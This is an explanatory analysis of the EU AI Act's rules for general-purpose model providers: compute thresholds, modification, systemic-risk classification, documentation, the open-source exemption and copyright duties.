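Many companies adapt others' models, usually by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Recital 97 of the Act recognises that this can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when. In the Commission's view, the company that makes the change becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

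Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion further tokens to exceed the one-third threshold. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens, already a lot of specialised text, would take 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about one five-thousandth of that threshold. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the more common case of a company that makes modest changes through a developer's online interface. This company is responsible for its AI system but has no duties for the model.

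If a company crossed the threshold in this example, it would have both tiers of duties. The original model is above 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission presumes that the modified version also has systemic risk. The company would have to notify the Commission and meet all the other second-tier duties for the new version. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

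The first-tier duties are lighter for a modifier than for the original provider. The modifier's documentation has to cover only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary only the data it added. These would be the modifier's main duties if the original had been an ordinary general-purpose model and the modification had not taken it over the systemic-risk threshold. A modifier from outside the EU would also need a representative there.

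According to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a company that significantly changes an older model after 2 August 2025 probably has to comply straight away for the modified version, even though the original provider has until August 2027.

Modifiers often do not know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not. Developers that keep their training compute secret therefore make the rule stricter for their customers. In the example above, a modifier without the true figure would become a provider at about a quarter of the compute that an informed one could use.

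When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission regards control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who modified the model, so the developer could be responsible for a change that its customer designed.

Developers can protect themselves by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests clauses that limit what customers may change, or that make customers pay if their breach leads to a fine for the developer. Open-source developers have less freedom to do this because they could lose their exemptions by imposing such restrictions.

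### Whether compute is a good test

Two of the Commission's reference models show that compute is an imperfect measure of generality. One has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, using 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above it. Recital 98 sets a minimum of a billion parameters, which suggests instead that the first model is general-purpose and the second is not.

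Even so, the criterion is probably good enough. The duties it triggers are mostly paperwork, a provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the large language models that most concern regulators were trained with far more than 10^23 FLOP. A test of actual abilities would be more accurate, but someone would have to choose the tasks, and a small company could not know the result until it had paid for the training. The Commission has said it may use benchmarks (standard tests of ability) in future.

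Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is a more serious difficulty. The small model gains abilities that took a great deal of compute to develop, but the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small model's total. The Commission also lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and its counting rules allow for the two to be legally the same model. In that case, the small model shares the large one's classification. Otherwise, the provider judges it on its own compute, and it may fall below both thresholds.

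*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the Act's compute threshold ignores the compute a model uses when it answers, although letting a model work longer on a problem can make it more capable without further training. This is mainly a weakness of the 10^25 FLOP threshold, since few models trained with about 10^23 FLOP would come close to the frontier this way.

The one-third rule is the least convincing use of compute. A company could take a model with freely available weights and remove its safety training with very little further training, which could greatly increase the model's risk. Under the guidelines, the Commission could still treat that company as a provider, because the underlying test is whether the change is significant and the compute figure is only indicative. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances",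 specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. A company that relied on this could fairly complain if the Commission later held it responsible for a smaller change.

The original developer must document its own model, but no one is clearly required to document modifications by others that use less than a third of the original model's training compute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this uncertainty to the Act, which never clearly defines an AI model, and so it is doubtful whether the rules cover some modified models at all. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the rule primarily forward-looking.

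Reinforcement learning may change that. The model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the scores determine how the model's parameters change. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts. The Commission has not explained whether this compute contributes directly to changing the parameters or is more like compute used to generate synthetic data. The answer could decide whether a company that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model becomes a provider, because only direct contributions count in that case.

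The amount of compute makes no difference when the original developer modifies its own model, because everything it does after pre-training counts as part of the same model. The Commission first proposed a stricter rule. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that under the April 2025 draft, a developer's own modification would have produced a distinct model if it used more than 3 × 10^21 FLOP. A large developer might then have had to treat several updates a year as new models. The Commission dropped the rule because it could not find a good boundary between minor and major changes, and it describes the present approach as one "for now".

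If a developer uses more compute on reinforcement learning than it used on pre-training, the law still treats the result as the same model. But if someone else modifies the model using a third as much compute as the original training, they normally become the provider of the modified model. This difference makes some sense, because the original developer is already responsible for the model and has to keep its documentation and any risk assessment up to date.

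## Deciding whether a model has systemic risk

The provider of a general-purpose model must next determine whether the model has systemic risk. In most cases, it only needs to compare the model's training compute with 10^25 FLOP. But that threshold stands in for a legal test of the model's capabilities, and a model can meet one without meeting the other. The law firm Pinsent Masons calls classification "not a straightforward process".

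### What the Act means by systemic risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, but the provider can try to show that it does not.

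Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, but nobody has to identify such a risk before a model is classified. A model that matches the best in the world is in the tier even if no one has found anything dangerous about it. The potential to do harm is normally not enough to bring in a model that is well behind the best. Classification is therefore closer to a ranking by ability, and providers look for actual risks afterwards, under Article 55.

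Because the ranking is relative, the level a model must reach to count as having high-impact capabilities rises as models improve. The European Commission explicitly does not tie these capabilities to a fixed level, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until the Commission changes it.

### Where the concept came from

The phrase "systemic risk" comes from financial regulation. After the 2008 banking crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board. Its founding regulation of 2010 defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The typical case is contagion, in which one bank fails, its creditors cannot pay their own debts, and healthy banks fail too. Regulators single out the largest and most interconnected banks and make them hold extra capital.

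The AI Act kept bank regulation's idea of extra duties for the few companies whose failures could hurt everybody else, but largely dropped the idea of contagion. A flaw that spreads from one model into thousands of products is a reasonable parallel to a bank failure, but a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon is dangerous even if no other product uses it. The Act also relies on testing and safeguards meant to prevent losses, rather than on capital to absorb them.

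The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, had already applied the term "systemic risk" to technology companies. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections. The AI Act imposes almost the same two duties, also under the Commission's supervision, but uses compute as a trigger instead of user numbers, which measure reach and are known only after launch. Compute is a rough measure of a model's ability, and a provider can estimate it before training. The AI Act also leaves out some of the earlier law's outside checks, including a compulsory yearly audit.

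US President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 had already used compute as a trigger. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The Spanish presidency's compromise text used the same figure four weeks later, before negotiators cut it to 10^25. The EU attached much heavier duties to its threshold than the US did, and made it a presumption that a provider can contest.

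The US executive order had a second threshold, of 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which the EU did not copy. The protein design model ESM3, trained with about 10^24 FLOP, would have been above the American threshold for biology but is well below the EU's single threshold. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the EU threshold, which was modelled on the order's, remains in force.

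### Two worked cases

Meta released two language models in 2024 that fall on either side of the threshold. The smaller has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By the formula for dense models, its training compute is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the threshold, so the provider does not have to notify the Commission. The larger model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

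6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the threshold. The Commission tolerates an error of up to 30% in an estimate, and an error that large would not change either result.

A model that starts below the threshold can cross it later, because the provider has to keep counting compute throughout the model's life. Suppose the provider of the smaller model decides to improve it with 5 trillion tokens of private synthetic data, generated by a model with 400 billion parameters. Generating the data takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training on it takes another 2.1 × 10^24, which brings the total to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the plan will take the model over the threshold.

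### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

In the notification, the provider states its compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how it reached the estimate, including any approximations. The provider files the notification through EU SEND, the European Commission's secure platform for documents.

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, providers must notify the Commission when a model has high-impact capabilities. Taken literally, this could include an unusually efficient model below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In practice, the Commission does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or meet the safety duties unless it has designated their model. This makes the rule much easier to follow, but it also lets the provider of a model with high-impact capabilities below the threshold wait for the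 Commission to notice it.

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue in its notification that the model should "exceptionally" not be classified as having systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The most natural argument is that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, supported by benchmark results, or by forecast results if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It then considers whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question, taking into account how far the model is above the threshold.

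A provider can also argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but no systemic risk. It is hard to see when this argument would succeed, because the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. Suppose a company has trained its model to refuse questions about making pathogens. In the Commission's view, the model still presents the risk, and the safeguard is one way of managing it. The company must still meet the obligations in Article 55, though it can use the safeguard to show that it does.

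Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it must first send the provider a draft decision and let the provider respond. A rejection confirms that the duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example because further training makes the model much more capable. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

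The procedure may help older models most. Meta launched its 405-billion-parameter model in July 2024, so it has until August 2027 to comply. The Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time of notification. If Meta notified the Commission in 2027, it could reasonably argue that its three-year-old model was no longer among them, although the model's compute would still count against it.

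Article 52 provides for reassessment only of models that the Commission has designated, so it is less clear whether a provider that notified the Commission when its model was among the most advanced can have it reclassified once rivals overtake it. The Commission has said it may consider new information submitted after a notification, which could lead to reclassification, but it has not promised to reclassify models as they age.

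### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's parameters, training data and compute, the types of input and output it handles, its benchmark results, and its numbers of business and individual users. They also include autonomy and access to tools, which the Commission has said can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

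The business-user criterion comes from the Spanish presidency's text, which put a model in the higher tier if it had 10,000 business users in the EU. In the final Act, the same number only creates a presumption that the model has a high impact because of its reach, and the Commission considers this impact along with the other criteria.

The Commission can also designate a model whose provider should have notified it and did not. The consequences differ between the routes:

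| How the model enters the tier | When the duties start | How the provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies the Commission that the model meets the threshold | When the model meets the threshold | By submitting arguments with the notification |
| The Commission designates a model whose provider failed to notify | When the model met the threshold; the provider may also be fined | Article 52 sets out no special procedure |
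| The Commission designates a model under Annex XIII | When the Commission informs the provider | By requesting reassessment after six months |

A request for reassessment must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. A provider that merely thinks the Commission was wrong would have to go to court. If the Commission keeps the designation after reassessing it, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

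### The missing public list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission appears not to have done so. Its pages on Article 52 and on the guidelines do not link to any list, and its description of the first year of supervision mentions notifications and dialogues without saying how many models they concerned. The Act sets no deadline for the first list, so it is hard to say exactly when the Commission became late. But providers have had to notify the Commission of such models since August 2025, and a basic list needs little more than each model's name and provider.

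The AI Office presumably has its own working list of systemic-risk models. It sent providers their first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked those with systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

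Without a public list, a downstream provider can find out whether the model it builds on is classified as having systemic risk only if the model's provider tells it. Researchers and journalists also cannot tell whether a company has failed to notify the Commission, or whether the Commission has quietly accepted a company's arguments for an exception.

### How many models are above the threshold

The best available counts of models with systemic risk are outside estimates. In 2024, the European Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" developed such models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, had identified more than 30 of them by June 2025. Many developers no longer disclose their compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it from clues such as the hardware they used.

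In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They also expected the number of new models above the threshold to grow each year.

These figures probably overstate how many models the rules cover. The Commission counts multiple releases from one pre-training run as a single model, and some models never reach the EU market. Every model in Epoch AI's count came out before August 2025, so any already on the EU market by then are still in their transition period. Nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows how many models above the threshold have launched in the EU since then.

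### Whether the compute threshold is out of date

The growth in numbers suggests the threshold is becoming too low. It was meant to capture the most advanced models, but a fixed threshold captures more ordinary ones each year as companies spend more on training. Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. They forecast that it would capture only about 14 to 16 new models a year. A relative threshold is closer to the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, but it would be harder to apply. A company would need to know how much compute its rivals had used, which they often keep secret, and a rival's new model could raise the threshold while the company was still training its own.

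More efficient training suggests instead that the threshold is too high. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its V3 model in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which was built on V3 and came close to the best American models of the time in mathematics and programming. Unless DeepSeek used much more compute that counts towards the total, such as to generate private synthetic data, R1 was below 10^25 FLOP but arguably had high-impact capabilities.

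R1 fits a longer trend of falling compute requirements. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model from April 2024 with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026, a sixteenth as much. The estimate is uncertain and the rate may have changed since, but even much slower progress would substantially reduce the compute needed over several years.

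Whether the threshold should cover a new model that matches an older one with less training compute depends on what the threshold is for. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it should leave the new model out, because more capable ones now exist. If it is meant to identify dangerous models, age and efficiency don't matter. If a model in 2024 could give real help to somebody making a weapon, a model with the same abilities in 2026 can too, however little compute it took to train and however far ahead the best models now are. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the first purpose, while the harms in its definition of systemic risk fit the second better. The Commission could therefore justify either raising or lowering the threshold.

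The threshold also ignores the compute that a model uses to answer. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses roughly a hundred times as much compute as one that writes 1,000. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how long their providers let them work and which tools they can use. Training a model to reason well adds to its training compute, but the amount can be small compared with pre-training.

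The main defence of the threshold is that it is only a first filter. Providers can rebut the classification of models it catches wrongly, and the Commission can designate models it misses. The Commission can also change the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In early 2025, the Commission said it might adjust the number or add further thresholds.

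The Commission does not seem to have used either power. The consolidated text of July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 and contains no additional benchmarks, and the AI Omnibus did not change Article 51. There is also no public record of a designation, though we can't be sure without the list.

The exact threshold hardly matters for the largest developers. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, so even a tenfold increase in the threshold would have left that model above it. The threshold works less well for companies that reach nearly the same abilities with less training compute. Designation is the right tool for their models, but it depends on the AI Office or the Scientific Panel finding and testing a model that its provider had no reason to report. The heavier duties start only when the Commission informs the provider. If the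 provider has already published the weights, people may have downloaded copies that later safeguards would not affect.

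## Documenting the model and using the open-source exemption

Providers of general-purpose models must prepare two sets of documentation, one for the authorities and one for companies that build on the model. Open-source providers can be exempt from both, but the conditions are strict enough to exclude some well-known models that anyone can download.

### What the Act requires

Annex XI of the Act lists what the authorities can ask to see (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex XI*). The list starts with a general description of the model: its intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. The provider must also explain how it trained the model and why it made the main design choices. It must record where the data came from, how it cleaned the data and checked for bias, how much compute and time the training took,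 and how much energy the model uses. The level of detail can vary with the model's size and risk.

For a model with systemic risk, the provider also documents its evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing and alignment work, and how the software components fit together. Signatories cover these items under the Code's safety chapter.

Annex XII, the list for downstream providers, is shorter. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page includes most of the same general description, plus what a company needs to connect the model to its own product, such as software versions and maximum input length. Downstream providers are also entitled to know the type and origin of the training data and how the model's provider curated it, but the annex does not cover compute, energy or design choices.

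For ordinary models, neither list includes evaluation results or known limitations. But Article 53 itself requires the technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, and the downstream documentation to give "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. Both annexes are minimum lists, so a provider could complete every item and still fail to comply with the article.

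### The Model Documentation Form

Oliver and Bommasani, who led the transparency working group, combined the two annexes into one form in the Transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories commit to recording all the information listed in the form, but they may use a different layout. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets these duties.

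The *Model Documentation Form* has columns that show who may see each item:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, model versions, release dates, any model it builds on | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| General architecture; types of input and output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
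| Hardware, software and tools needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |
| Training process and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Type of data, broad sources and curation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained data and checked it for bias and illegal content | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
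| Energy used in training; compute used for a sample task | Yes | Yes | No |

The recommended lengths for the written answers add up to about 3,000 words, of which downstream providers receive about 1,100. That is little work for a company that has spent millions of euros on training, and most of the answers should already be in its engineering records.

The ranges are a compromise over trade secrets. For Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, the AI Office would see 4.1 × 10^11 parameters and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A national authority would see a parameter range of "100B–500B" and a compute figure of 10^25 FLOP. A downstream provider would see the same parameter range but no compute figure. Annex XII lists the "number of parameters", so it is debatable whether a range is enough.

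Companies that modify models also need the missing compute figure to apply the one-third rule. A modifier that builds its own product on the model could argue that it needs the figure to meet its duties under the Act, but the original provider might reply that the figure is a trade secret.

Downstream providers see little about data sources beyond ticked boxes. The options include web crawling, user data, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, and private synthetic data. The description of curation is more informative, with a recommended length of 300 words.

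In the fields on use, the provider can describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts, and either the systems that suit the model or those that do not. A list of unsuitable systems would usually tell a customer more, but the form does not require one.

### The dispute over energy

Signatories report the energy they used for training in megawatt-hours. If they cannot estimate it because a compute or hardware supplier has not given them critical information, they may enter "N/A" and should record what information is missing. In October 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained that this exception contradicts the Act, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025).

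The Commission had replied to Lagodinsky that it could judge only whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to address the energy exception and to explain why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the Code (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

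Lagodinsky seems to be right about the law. Annex XI requires a provider to document its model's "known or estimated" energy consumption and lets it base an estimate on the computational resources it used. A provider can almost always make a rough estimate. For example, 4,000 chips running for 60 days add up to 5.8 million chip-hours. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 1.5 kilowatts, training takes about 8,600 megawatt-hours. That estimate could be far off, but it is much more useful than "N/A".

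The exception may do little harm in practice, because the European Commission says the AI Office will make its own estimate if a provider gives none. The Commission can also set a common measurement method through a delegated act. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, the Commission consulted companies in 2026 on how to measure energy use in training and operation, and on a possible energy label for AI.

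### Access, updates and retention

Providers must give downstream providers the part of the documentation meant for them without waiting for a request. Signatories also publish contact details so that anyone entitled to more information can ask for it. When the AI Office requests the part meant for authorities, it must state the legal basis and purpose, and can ask only for strictly necessary items. Everyone who receives information from the form must keep it confidential. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of the documentation, but they don't have to.

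The documentation must be complete when the model goes on the market. Signatories then update it when something relevant changes, including when they release a new version of the model, and keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model first went on the market.

Mistral, which has signed the Code, offered a public preview of its Large 4 model on 6 October 2026. It then trained the model for three more weeks, which raised its scores in coding and cyber defence, and released the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). If the preview counted as placing the model on the market, as seems likely, Mistral needed complete documentation by 6 October and an update about three weeks later. It must keep the first version of the documentation until October 2036. If it replaces a version in 2034, it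 would need to keep the old one for only two more years.

### How a known limitation reaches a hiring tool

Suppose company A finds in its own tests that its model scores CVs in Italian less consistently than CVs in English. Company B, in Milan, wants to use the model to rank job applicants.

The form has no field for this limitation. Company A could write in one field that the model is unsuitable for ranking applicants, but it could also list suitable systems there and leave the problem out. The field on bias covers the training data, not the finished model's behaviour, and company B does not receive it.

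Company B therefore has to ask company A for more information. If company A is a signatory, it must provide what company B needs to understand the model's relevant limitations or to meet company B's own duties under the Act, within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. But company B may not know what to ask for. If it requests "evaluation results", it may get only a table of general benchmarks. Company A would find it harder to avoid a specific question, such as whether the model is consistent across languages when scoring CVs.

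Company B can easily show why it needs the answer. Mayer Brown explains that the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 treats a tool that filters and ranks candidates as high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. The high-risk duties will not apply to company B until December 2027, but it has to choose a model and design the tool well before then.

Company A could still invoke trade secrets, which both Article 53 and the Code protect. It would have a reasonable case for withholding its test questions, or the fact that the problem comes from a shortage of Italian text in its training data, since competitors would like to know the mix of languages. It would have a much weaker case for hiding the limitation itself. Competitors would learn very little from one sentence saying that scores are less consistent in Italian, and without it company B can hardly have the "good understanding"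 that the Act requires.

Neither Article 53 nor the Transparency chapter sets out a quick way to settle such a disagreement. Company B can complain to the AI Office, but it would probably get an answer sooner by testing the model on a few hundred Italian CVs.

The trade-secret reservation in Article 53 applies only to the documentation for downstream providers. Company A cannot use it to refuse documentation to the authorities, who must keep what they receive confidential. A national authority that inspects the hiring tool could therefore learn about the limitation through the AI Office even if company B has never heard of it.

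### The conditions for the open-source exemption

A provider can use the exemption if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

- Does the licence let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model?
- Has the provider published the weights, along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model?
- Is the model available without payment or another form of monetisation?
- Is the model free of systemic risk?

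In its guidelines, the Commission interprets these conditions as allowing a licence to require users to credit the developer or to distribute modified versions on the same terms. A licence can also contain proportionate safety terms that forbid uses posing a significant risk to the public. It cannot limit the model to research, require a separate licence for particular commercial uses, or impose extra conditions once a product has a certain number of users.

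The published information on use must cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what a company needs to integrate it. Company B might learn more about the Italian CVs from an exempt open model than from a commercial one, because the provider must publish the model's limitations to qualify for the exemption.

A provider monetises its model, and so loses the exemption, if it charges for use above a certain scale, makes users buy support, or offers the model only on its own website with adverts. Collecting users' personal data for anything other than security also counts as monetisation. The provider can still sell optional extras, such as a premium version or technical support, as long as the model itself remains free and usable without them.

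An exempt provider does not have to write either set of documentation or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. It must still cooperate with the authorities, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission explains that the last two duties remain because published weights reveal little about the data or how the provider obtained it.

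The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, whatever their licence. Openness replaces some of the documentation required for ordinary models, but it is a poor substitute for testing whether a model could help somebody build a weapon. A model can lose the exemption after its release if further training takes it over 10^25 FLOP or the Commission designates it. The provider would then have to produce the documentation for a model that may already be running on thousands of computers.

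### Applying the conditions to three models

Mistral released Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. Mistral also sells access to Large 3 through its own platform, but this should not count as monetisation because customers can download the weights for free. The licence and the weights meet the exemption's conditions. It is harder to tell whether the model's training compute exceeded the systemic-risk threshold. Large 3 uses about 41 billion parameters for each token, so by the usual formula it would have crossed the threshold if Mistral trained it on more than about 41 trillion tokens. Outsiders can't easily check this because the European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open models are, found no information on the pre-training data.

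Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, released in 2024, does not qualify for the open-source exemption because of its licence. Anyone can download the weights, and the training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta. This clause affects only a few companies, but the guidelines specifically rule out restrictions based on the number of users. Meta must therefore produce both sets of documentation, though only from August 2027 if the model was on the EU market before August 2025.

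Mistral's Large 4 probably fails two of the exemption's conditions. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model's licence adapts the permissive MIT licence and lets companies use the model for free until they sell hosting of it to others. The guidelines do not allow a separate licence for a specific commercial use, so this restriction seems to disqualify the model.

Large 4 is also likely to have systemic risk. Mistral trained it from scratch for about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, as Franzen reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'* (2026). If each chip has a peak speed of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and reached 40% of it, the total is:

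4,000 × (5.2 × 10^6 seconds) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

This is twice the threshold, and the total would fall below it only if the chips had run at less than about 20% of their peak speed. The other method is less conclusive. Large 4 uses 49 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, so it would need about 34 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. That is a large amount, but one of the Commission's reference models, which is much smaller, was trained on 36 trillion. Mistral had not published its technical report when it released the weights, so the estimate could change.

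### Whether the exemption is justified

The case for the exemption is that open models help research and smaller companies, and that anyone can examine them. Company B can run an open model on its own computers, test it on as many CVs as it likes and keep the same version for years. If it can reach a model only through company A's servers, it depends much more on what company A tells it. Many open models also come from universities and small teams without lawyers. For a small team outside Europe, being excused from appointing an EU representative may matter more than being excused from filling in the form.

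The objection is that weights show what a model does but not what went into it. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused Mistral of "open-washing" for publishing the weights of Large 3 while keeping the training data secret. In his view, nobody can properly evaluate a model or test its compliance without documentation of the data. That claim is too strong, since company B can measure how a model treats Italian CVs without seeing any training data. But company B cannot tell whether a benchmark score is high because the model saw the questions in training, and it may struggle to find the cause of a bias.

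The exemption also leaves a gap for high-risk products. The Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, excludes open-source AI systems from most of its rules unless they are high-risk. If company B builds its hiring tool on an exempt model, it will have the same duties as any other company in its position but no right to the information in Annex XII.

On balance, the exemption is reasonable for the duties towards the authorities but harder to defend for data curation. The required description of curation is a few hundred words at most, and testing a model cannot fully reveal how its data was curated. The public training summary provides some of this information.

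### How well providers document their models

There is little public evidence on this because the technical documentation is confidential. The Index found that Mistral had published the weights of the base and finished versions of Large 3, but not the training code or any information about the data used in either stage of training. Mistral offers technical documentation for customers on a separate website, its AI Governance Hub, so companies that build on the model may know more than the Index's public entry shows.

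None of this shows a breach of the Act, since a provider can publish very little and still have complete documentation. The AI Office is better placed to judge, but it has been able to compel providers to hand over their documentation only since August 2026.

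## Complying with copyright law and summarising training data

Among other duties, Article 53 requires providers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The policy governs how the provider gathers its data. The summary is supposed to give authors, publishers and other affected people enough information to exercise their rights.

### The exception for text and data mining

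A company has to copy text, images or recordings before it can train a model on them. Under EU law, it needs the rightsholder's permission to do this unless an exception applies, as Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (2024) explains. The relevant exceptions, in the EU's 2019 copyright directive, cover text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find patterns, trends and other information. Article 3 is for scientific research, while Article 4 is open to anyone, including companies that mine for profit.

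Article 4 applies only if the company has lawful access to the work and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved the right to mine it, which is usually called opting out. For content on the open web, the directive's main example of an appropriate opt-out is a machine-readable notice. AI companies can therefore copy a newspaper's articles for free unless it opts out, in which case it can refuse or ask for a licence fee.

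The EU adopted the directive more than three years before ChatGPT, and lawyers disagree about how much of AI training the exception covers. The European Copyright Society (ECS, 2025) considers that it can cover some training operations but certainly not every stage from curating a dataset to generating an image or text. However, Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive, which would make little sense if the exception never applied to training.

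German courts have started to define the exception's limits. In November 2025, the Munich regional court ruled that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised. A month later, Hamburg's higher regional court ruled that it did cover copying a photograph to compile a dataset for AI training. The photo agency's website terms prohibited this, but the court held that software could not reliably read such a notice in 2021, when the copying took place.

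### The Code's copyright measures

The Code's copyright chapter, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full, contains five measures. A signatory that follows them can show that it has the copyright policy Article 53 requires, but it can still lose a copyright case, because only the courts decide what copyright law requires.

Under the first measure, signatories set out their copyright policy in a single document and make named parts of their organisation responsible for it. The Code encourages but does not require signatories to publish a summary of the policy.

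Under the second measure, on lawful access, signatories commit not to get around paywalls or other technical barriers when they use crawlers, the programs that visit and copy web pages. They also agree to exclude websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent commercial pirates.

The third measure covers opt-outs. Signatories' crawlers must obey robots.txt, a text file in which a website's operator lists the pages that particular crawlers may not visit. Because the operator controls this file, a photographer whose picture appears on a newspaper's site cannot use it to opt out. The Code therefore also requires signatories to respect other machine-readable opt-outs, such as metadata attached to an image. These must either come from a recognised standards body or be technically advanced, widely used and generally agreed in talks at EU level.

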